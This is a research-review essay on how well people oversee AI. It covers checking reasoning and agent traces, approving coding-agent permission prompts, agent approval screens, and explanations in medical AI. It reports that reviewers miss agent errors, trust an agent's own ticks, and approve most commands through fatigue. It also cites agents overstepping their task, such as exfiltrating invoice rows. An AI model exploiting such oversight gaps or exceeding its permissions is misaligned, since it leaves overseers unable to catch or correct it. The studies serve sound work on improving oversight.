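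People can find many mistakes in a short chain of thought when they are asked to look for them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 participants ten solutions each to school maths problems and asked them whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Participants detected 73.5% of the errors when they had ordinary text and 85.6% when they had a diagram that linked each number to the steps that used it. With the diagram they took 58 seconds per problem instead of 65.

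These participants had good reason to be suspicious, because 450 of the 500 solutions in the study's pool contained a planted error. Each solution also had only four to seven steps. A chatbot user usually expects the answer to be right, and may face reasoning with a hundred steps.

Readers may also be less critical when they like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants tended to detect fewer errors in a model's reasoning when their agreement with its verdict and their trust were higher. They often missed omitted steps, perhaps because readers fill in such gaps themselves. Causation could run in either direction, since someone who misses a flaw has less reason to disagree with the verdict.

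Chen and colleagues tried to make long reasoning traces easier to check. They first surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that the reasoning was too long and that corrections and changes of direction made it hard to connect a conclusion with its premises. Some said they checked steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew, which is verification in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, which marks possible errors in red and draws lines from each step to the steps that depend on it.

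A mathematics student used it on a 97-step solution to an arithmetic problem. Starting from the final answer, she followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. A doctoral student examined reasoning about baseball statistics, in which the model first recalled a figure and added "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as fact without new evidence, so someone who started reading in the middle would not have seen that it was uncertain.

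The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated its help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7 on average. Chen and colleagues did not have them do the same work with plain text, so the ratings aren't evidence that they found more errors or worked faster with the tool. In tests on 13 traces, the tool found an average of 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. A user would still have to read most of the flagged steps carefully, and one participant said that working out the cause of an error took a "fair amount of reasoning".

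### What people say about reading it

All these studies asked people to examine the reasoning. There appear to be no published gaze, click or log data on how often ordinary users open a reasoning trace, or how much of it they read, when nobody has asked them to. So far, the evidence on everyday reading is self-reported.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes themselves, and 67.0% said they checked its reasoning trace, logs or sequence of actions. But 42.1% of those who answered a later question said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information.

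These answers are compatible, because the same person can check the reasoning sometimes and skip it at other times. They also combine reasoning with logs, so the share of people who read the reasoning itself could be well below 67%. One interviewee said that following the reasoning too closely would turn them from a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything."

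Even so, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 47.7% wanted more transparency about its activity. The researchers don't report how many of these people also skipped the reasoning already available to them. It can be sensible to want a record without reading it every day, since a log is useful after something goes wrong. But if developers respond to these requests by displaying more text, users may read no more than before.

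Software practitioners may also misjudge their own reading. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which developers reviewed code differently from how they said they intended to. The code was labelled as a language model's work, and the experiment did not examine reasoning traces, but a similar eye-tracking study could test the survey's answers.

### Errors that a reasonable process can hide

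An action trace gives a reviewer something more concrete to check than a chain of thought, because it records what the agent did, such as opening pages and pressing buttons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check these traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. It displays the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

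In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Together, the participants and the agent got the wrong result on 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 comparisons of aquarium tickets.

In the failed pizza order, someone read the trace and believed it. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket, but the browser showed only two. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to a section with more recipes. A trace of actions is poorly suited to revealing this error because it has no entry for a section the agent never read.

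In six of the attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw in the trace that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but did not act on the doubt, adding, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants generally found the traces long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result and went back to the trace only if something seemed wrong. This saves time, but reviewers who work this way will miss a wrong answer that looks plausible.

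In the second study, participants judged finished tasks with the help of three shorter displays. The original trace remained available beside each one.

| Display | Wrong answers correctly judged | Right answers correctly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's main actions | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

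The checklist showed what had to be true for the answer to be right and which choices the agent had made without asking, such as assuming that a museum member would bring no guests. Each display came with its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But the agent can follow a reasonable process, such as visiting the right website and looking in the right directory, and still misread what it finds there. The flowchart showed the agent's steps clearly but hid much of what happened during them. Some participants cited the mere presence of supporting evidence as a reason to accept an answer, much as the presence of an explanation may have swayed people in earlier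 experiments.

The process was useful when a reviewer compared it with the task's requirements. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of an online review had a child, which was one of the conditions. People also struggled to understand the checklist without the process, and they returned to the full trace more often from the checklist than from the other displays.

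Participants ranked the original trace below the three displays, on average, for overall preference. But the eight who also ranked them for checking an answer put the original first because it had the most detail. They seem to have valued the full trace but disliked using it. Rankings varied widely from person to person, so eight people are too few to establish this as a general pattern.

### A faster display that made people surer of their mistakes

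For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

The researchers report their results as Hedges' *g*, a measure of effect size. It expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results typically vary:

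*g* = *c* × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

The factor *c* is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. This gives

0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

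The minus sign means the new display was faster. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whatever the sign.

| Measure | Old display | New display | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time over all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
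| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Based on the published percentages and averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came entirely from the right answers, of which participants mistakenly rejected two with the old display and none with the new. The redesign may therefore have helped people find errors faster, but it did not help them find more.

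The intervals are wide, and most include zero. The interval for the increase in false confidence only just excludes zero, and its calculation treats 22 judgements as independent although they came from at most 12 people. So it would be risky to conclude that such displays generally make people overconfident. But the result shows why a designer who measured only speed and confidence could mistake this redesign for a clear success.

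Part of the problem may be that a green tick beside a requirement meant only that the agent reported meeting it, so if the report was wrong, the tick was wrong too. Reviewers who relied on the ticks were trusting the agent's report, while those who opened the screenshots or the website were verifying the answer in the strict sense. The researchers suspect that the incorrect ticks made people more confident.

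Participants often repeated calculations or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, but then missed an error elsewhere. One said they could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent's search was complete. Many also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Few people would do this for an everyday question, because it removes the benefit of having an agent.

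### Approving one command after another

Permission prompts interrupt the work, so people have less time for each decision than when they review a finished task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands were safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The figure for plans shows that many users of the same product are willing to say no, but reviewing a plan is very different from reviewing a command. A plan arrives before much work has happened, covers the whole task, and may conflict with what the user wants even if it is safe. A command may be one of a hundred small steps towards a goal the user has already approved. Differences in attention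 alone therefore can't explain the gap between 3% and 39%.

Anthropic used a planted test to measure attention more directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. (Approving it had no harmful effect.)

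Almost nine in ten people also failed to follow the hidden instruction in Spillner and colleagues' study, but those participants could ignore the explanation and still answer correctly. The testers had to approve or refuse the dangerous command itself, and they could see it without reading a long rationale. If people overlook this much in a prompt that requires a decision, they may well overlook more in optional text beside it. The experiment with the testers did not test that, because it did not compare displays with and without reasons.

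The company published these results to support a move from human to automated review, so it had an interest in showing that people perform poorly. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and a developer whose project is at stake may read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than a developer working alone late in the day.

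People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down attention until approving becomes a habit. Anthropic's article does not report how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether they resembled the others. Those who did may have clicked quickly from the start, which could account for some of the drop.

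Software practitioners describe the same process in themselves. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting, and another remembered worrying about permissions at first: "But after a while, I feel like, okay, it's asking for similar permissions."

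Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants who could set rules in advance chose "ask" for most of them, yet participants overall explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. They seem to have valued being asked, even though it gave them little protection.

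### What a better prompt can add

Reviewers sometimes approve a bad action because the prompt leaves out the information that would reveal the problem, not because they are fatigued. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent had copied the individual invoice rows into that file, which even an attentive reviewer could not learn from the prompt.

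The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
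| The same facts, with a statement of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the consequence statement on the last screen that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The statement links to the supporting log entries, but the reviewer still has to compare the result with the original instructions.

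Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Volunteers with the full log approved far fewer unsafe requests than those with a short description and answered more questions about the situation correctly, so they must have read at least some of it. Adding the consequence statement may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues accept that there may be no real difference between the two screens.

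These results are more encouraging than those from the Magentic-UI studies, perhaps partly because of where the information came from. The log comes from a separate monitor that records only what the agent did, not what it wrote about its actions, so volunteers who used the log were checking the request against outside evidence. The tasks were also very different, since each volunteer had to compare a request with a stated rule, while the Magentic-UI participants had to decide whether an answer was true.

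An incorrect consequence statement could mislead people in the same way as a wrong green tick. Every statement in this experiment was correct, and the researchers say a future study should test whether reviewers notice incorrect ones. The statements also did not help when the violation depended on a connection across several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

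Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers soon had reason to read carefully. Each volunteer also made only 12 decisions, too few to show how people review requests after 50. A developer who spent 33 seconds on each of a hundred prompts in a day would need about 55 minutes, nearly all of it for safe requests.

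## Reading chest X-rays: when explanations do change what people check

Volunteers who reviewed an agent's requests approved fewer unsafe ones when the screen gave them facts to compare with the user's instructions. This kind of comparison is even easier with an AI system that reads chest X-rays, because the image is on the screen beside the advice and anyone who doubts the advice can look again. A 2026 eye-tracking experiment found that people looked back at the image more when they were given one kind of explanation, especially when the advice was wrong. This is some of the strongest evidence that people don't simply ignore explanations, but the evidence that their decisions improved is much weaker.

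### A card that sends people back to the image

In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training whether chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The group included three levels of experience: 26 medical students on clinical placements, 18 resident physicians and 12 more senior attending physicians. Each participant saw 24 X-rays, all with a recommendation that was labelled as the AI's but had been prepared by the researchers. Eighteen of the recommendations matched the diagnosis recorded in the image database, and six gave the opposite answer.

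Half of the participants also had a "View evidence" button. It opened a card that named an area of the X-ray to inspect and signs to look for there, such as blunting of the normally sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. The card contained no diagnosis, confidence score or heat map. Han and colleagues call it a verifiable explanation because it helps people check the recommendation against the image. People who read the card have consulted the explanation, but they verify the recommendation in the strict sense only if they look for those signs on the X-ray.

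| When the recommendation was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts of gaze between recommendation and X-ray, per case | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 s | 5.1 s |
| Accepted the recommendation without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the recommendation after a recorded check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected the recommendation, with or without a check | 51.2% | 56.5% |

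The differences in gaze shifts and viewing time were statistically significant and, as supporters of explanations would hope, larger when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. Doctors in the simulated intensive-care ward showed no such increase in looking back at the patient's data, but they had chosen their doses before they saw the recommendation. Han and colleagues did not ask their participants to make a judgement first.

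The improvement in decisions is much less certain. The rise from 51.2% to 56.5% is about nine more correct rejections among 168 decisions, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. People with the card also took longer, and they spent about the same share of their time on the X-ray as people without it.

It isn't clear how many people read the card. The published percentages imply that people who had the button opened the card or zoomed in on the X-ray in only about 38% of the cases with wrong advice. The researchers could not separate the two actions in their data, so we know only that people opened the card in at most about 38% of those cases. Some of the extra looking may have come from people who never opened the card, if the words "View evidence" reminded them to check.

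The group with the card also happened to include more students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28), and students may look at X-rays differently from experienced doctors. The researchers did not report ratings of the card, so the experiment shows a change in behaviour but not whether participants valued the explanation.

### Arrows and highlighted areas

Earlier X-ray experiments recorded what people decided but not where they looked. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 223 physicians in the United States and Canada eight cases, but could analyse the results for only six. Every case came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, which the researchers attributed either to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist. On some X-rays, arrows pointed to the area the diagnosis was based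 on.

Adding arrows to the advice raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the 117 internal medicine and emergency physicians, who often read X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. These physicians also rated the quality of the advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, so both their opinion of the advice and their decisions improved. Among the 106 radiologists, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points and the rating by 0.11 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

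All the advice was correct, so physicians who agreed with it counted as accurate whether the arrows had helped them see the problem or merely made the advice look more authoritative. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, physicians had often failed to reject wrong advice. On the hardest case, even radiologists appeared to benefit substantially from the arrows, which suggests that the arrows helped people see the problem, though a hard case also leaves more room for persuasion.

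Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan also tested wrong advice in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

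Two of the nine cases had no AI prediction, and one had advice from an imaginary colleague. In the other six, the predictions came from either a standard model or one deliberately given a systematic bias. The explanations highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

Clinicians working without AI were right about 73% of the time. According to Healthcare Dive, the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by about 9 points with them, and that 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant.

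These results don't show whether clinicians overlooked the highlighting or misread it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the main difficulty is misreading, since a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A highlighted patch of lung shows which area affected the prediction, but not what the model detected there. Han and colleagues' card gave both a sign to look for and a place to look. Including the sign may help, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

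### Written explanations for physicians and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of skin to compare written explanations with predictions alone, both for physicians and for people without medical training. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

The 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 images showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

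| | Prediction alone | Prediction with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |

The text made the AI more influential whether it was right or wrong. It helped on balance because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the text would be worse than the bare prediction once the AI's accuracy *p* fell below the point where the extra gain equals the extra loss:

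*p* × (13.4 − 8.6) = (1 − *p*) × (21.1 − 14.6)

This gives a *p* of about 58%.

Many of the misleading explanations referred to real features of the image. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma and gave as a reason that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and a person could see some in the photograph. But the public lacked the experience to judge whether there was enough to suggest cancer, so checking the explanation against the image could make a wrong answer more convincing to them.

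The 153 primary-care physicians had the harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses for each image. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant.

Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose, so wrong advice could have replaced many of their wrong answers with different wrong answers. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right. This difference supports the idea that expertise helps, but it doesn't show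 how often physicians adopted the AI's mistakes.

Specialists did benefit from written reasons in a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. Some radiologists worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. (The researchers call this last type a chain of thought, but in their printed example the diagnosis comes first and the reasons follow, so it is closer to a written rationale.)

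Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer. Yet radiologists rated the different kinds of advice about equally helpful, so developers choosing a format by these ratings would have had no reason to pick the most effective one.

Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer. The advantage over the short answer remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but that excluded many of the cases where the AI could make a difference.

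Spitzer and colleagues' figures offer little support for their argument that the step-by-step explanations helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the step-by-step explanation and 25% to 31% of the time with the short answer. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained a mistake (94%) than when it did not (91%). The explanations seem to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice, without leading them to examine every reason closely.

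### Making people think before they accept advice

Another approach is to change when people see the advice and its explanation. Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. Hospitals do this with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on AI advice with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

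The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. It suggested replacements and explained them with figures for flavour and carbohydrate reduction. The researchers tried three forms of cognitive forcing:

- People made a decision, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds before the suggestion and explanation appeared.
- People saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.

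For comparison, two simpler displays showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. Another condition had no AI.

| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Explained advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, so people accepted wrong advice less often. They chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time with forcing and 64% with the simpler displays. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly. But even with forcing, people did far worse on meals where the AI was wrong than they would have without AI. Accuracy over all meals was also almost the same with forcing as with the simpler displays, so forcing probably made people benefit less from good advice.

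Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This reverses the usual gap, because people decide better with a design they like less. The evidence is less direct than it sounds, because people found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in their trust and in their wish to use the system frequently were not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with the simpler displays, and the wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 and 3.78.

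The clearer finding is that people who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it, performed worse when it was wrong. This correlation doesn't prove that the forcing itself made people dislike the system, because someone who trusts an AI is more likely to accept its mistakes under any design.

Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than others on the full task, which required finding the right ingredient and its best replacement. When the AI was wrong, they went from 2% to 11% on this task. Other people went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient. With a forced pause, people save no time by accepting advice at once, but they still have to be willing to use the pause to think.

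In a more recent test of deciding first, Xu and colleagues had half of their participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction and showed the other half the prediction from the start. After two rounds of decisions, the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI's prediction first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

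But deciding first may make doctors resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Deciding first therefore seems most useful where wrong advice is especially dangerous and the doctor is likely to reach a sound judgement alone, as in the simulated intensive-care ward.

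### Looking more and deciding better

Another eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), measured both gaze and accuracy as 76 dermatologists distinguished melanomas from moles in 16 magnified images. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's diagnosis, then judged the same images with explanations that described the features dermatologists use and marked where those features appeared.

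Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles given equal weight, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the explanations always came second, some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. Dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the images were complex, so extra looking was partly a sign of difficulty. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the same could be true of the gaze shifts in the X-ray experiment.

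The evidence card, the arrows and the dermatologists' explanations all pointed to something specific in the image, and the people using them had at least some training in what it should look like. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about answers that are easy to check. But a blunted corner on an X-ray or a suspicious asymmetry in a mole, unlike a path through a maze, is easy to check only for someone who can recognise it. Han and colleagues' participants had clinical training and access to the card, but they still accepted more than two-fifths of the wrong recommendations.

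## Why stated value and actual use come apart

Han and colleagues' evidence card led people to look back at an X-ray, but the feature lists in the intensive-care experiments had no visible effect on doctors' doses. An account of why people value explanations without using them must therefore also predict when they will use them. There are four main candidates. Reading an explanation may take more effort than it is worth. The presence of reasons may reassure people, whatever the content. People may misreport how they make decisions. Or a rating may measure something other than usefulness in the decision at hand. More than one of these can be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions, and none fits every case.

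### When reading costs more than it returns

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat relying on an AI system as a choice between strategies. People can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort but lets errors through. They can also do the task alone or check the AI's answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. They weigh the effort of each strategy against the benefit of being right, often unconsciously. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

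In a hypothetical case, someone reviews 100 AI recommendations, ten of which are wrong. Each error they miss takes 30 minutes to fix. Redoing the work takes ten minutes per recommendation and catches every error, while reading an explanation takes two.

| What the reviewer does | Minutes spent checking | Errors missed | Minutes lost to errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
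| Reads explanations that expose 8 of the 10 errors | 200 | 2 | 60 | 260 |
| Reads explanations that expose 1 of the 10 errors | 200 | 9 | 270 | 470 |
| Redoes all the work | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The reviewer saves time by reading the better explanations, but loses time by reading the worse ones. In general, reading beats accepting when

*t* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *t* is the reading time, *p* the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the share of errors the explanation exposes, and *L* the time lost to each error. For the better explanations, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes, just above the two minutes that reading takes. For the worse ones it is 0.3 minutes.

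If the reviewer can redo each piece of work in one minute, even the better explanations aren't worth reading, because redoing all 100 pieces takes 100 minutes and catches every error. Reading them becomes more worthwhile when errors are more serious. If each error wastes 300 minutes, the total time is 3,000 minutes when the reviewer accepts everything and only 800 when they read the better explanations.

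Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

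The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. It reduced this overreliance in 50 by 50 mazes, which are hard to solve unaided. The researchers had also expected a benefit in the 25 by 25 mazes, so their prediction was only partly right.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Participants who read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze accepted more wrong exits than those who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as those who had no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent.

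The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation too. The lower payment changed after each choice to find when the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits in a medium maze were worth ten cents. But value and use agreed here, since people put the higher value on the kind of explanation that had helped others catch errors.

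Chan's participants, by contrast, bid less for an explanation when it became more useful. They had to imagine what it might reveal, whereas the maze participants had already used explanations to solve several mazes. People may be better at valuing explanations they have used than ones they have only heard about.

The maze experiments recorded which exits people accepted, but not whether they read the explanations. The explanations were also ideal because they always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong, which lists of influential features rarely do.

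The intensive-care results fit the model fairly well. In the simulated ward, doctors had already examined the patient, so judging the AI's dose took little effort, and the explanations did not expose the error. Festor and colleagues report that doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's advice, so they were not ignoring the system altogether.

A larger experiment suggests that doctors can also correct less obvious errors. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical-care physicians imperfect advice on six complex cases. Always following a simple recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw those recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3%, so they must have relied heavily on their own judgement.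 Physicians who saw less prescriptive advice chose it in 42.9%.

Clinicians seem to want help most when their own judgement leaves several options open. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of AI support for sepsis treatment, clinicians did not welcome AI input on standard decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, but were more open to it when deciding how much fluid to give. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians did not have time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. A clinician could read such evidence once and rely on it for hundreds of patients.

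Under the model, people should also read more when they suspect an error, because suspicion raises *p*. Consistent with this, the online participants spent longer on their final choice when the AI disagreed with them, and the pilots checked low-risk recommendations less once they could see the probability of success.

Other cases are harder to reconcile with the view that people skip checking when the effort outweighs the benefit. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions they could have caught at a glance. The pilots who received a false fire warning had much to lose by not checking it, although they were in a hurry. The loan officers who chose not to see the explanation avoided it because of what it might reveal, not because it took long to read.

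The model can also be made to fit almost any result after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in some earlier experiments because the task was too easy or the explanation too complicated, but they did not measure how much effort either required in those experiments. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied the effort required and stated most of their predictions in advance.

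### Reasons as a sign of competence

The mere presence of an explanation might also make a system look competent. If so, people could sincerely value explanations without reading them closely, and an explanation that gives no real information should raise trust about as much as one that does. Researchers call such uninformative explanations "placebic".

The idea comes from an experiment at a university photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had someone approach 120 people who were about to make copies and ask to go first. The person asking gave no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person being asked, and large if they had more.

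| Agreed to the request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script for small favours and accept any reason, but start to think about the reason when the favour is larger. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because each of the first two groups in the top row contained 15 people. The effect of the empty reason is the difference between nine people agreeing in one group and 14 in the other.

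In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes repeated parts of the experiment and found that the content of the reason did affect whether people agreed. Researchers often overlook such doubts. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) found 1,514 citations of the original paper, including recent ones that repeat its finding uncritically.

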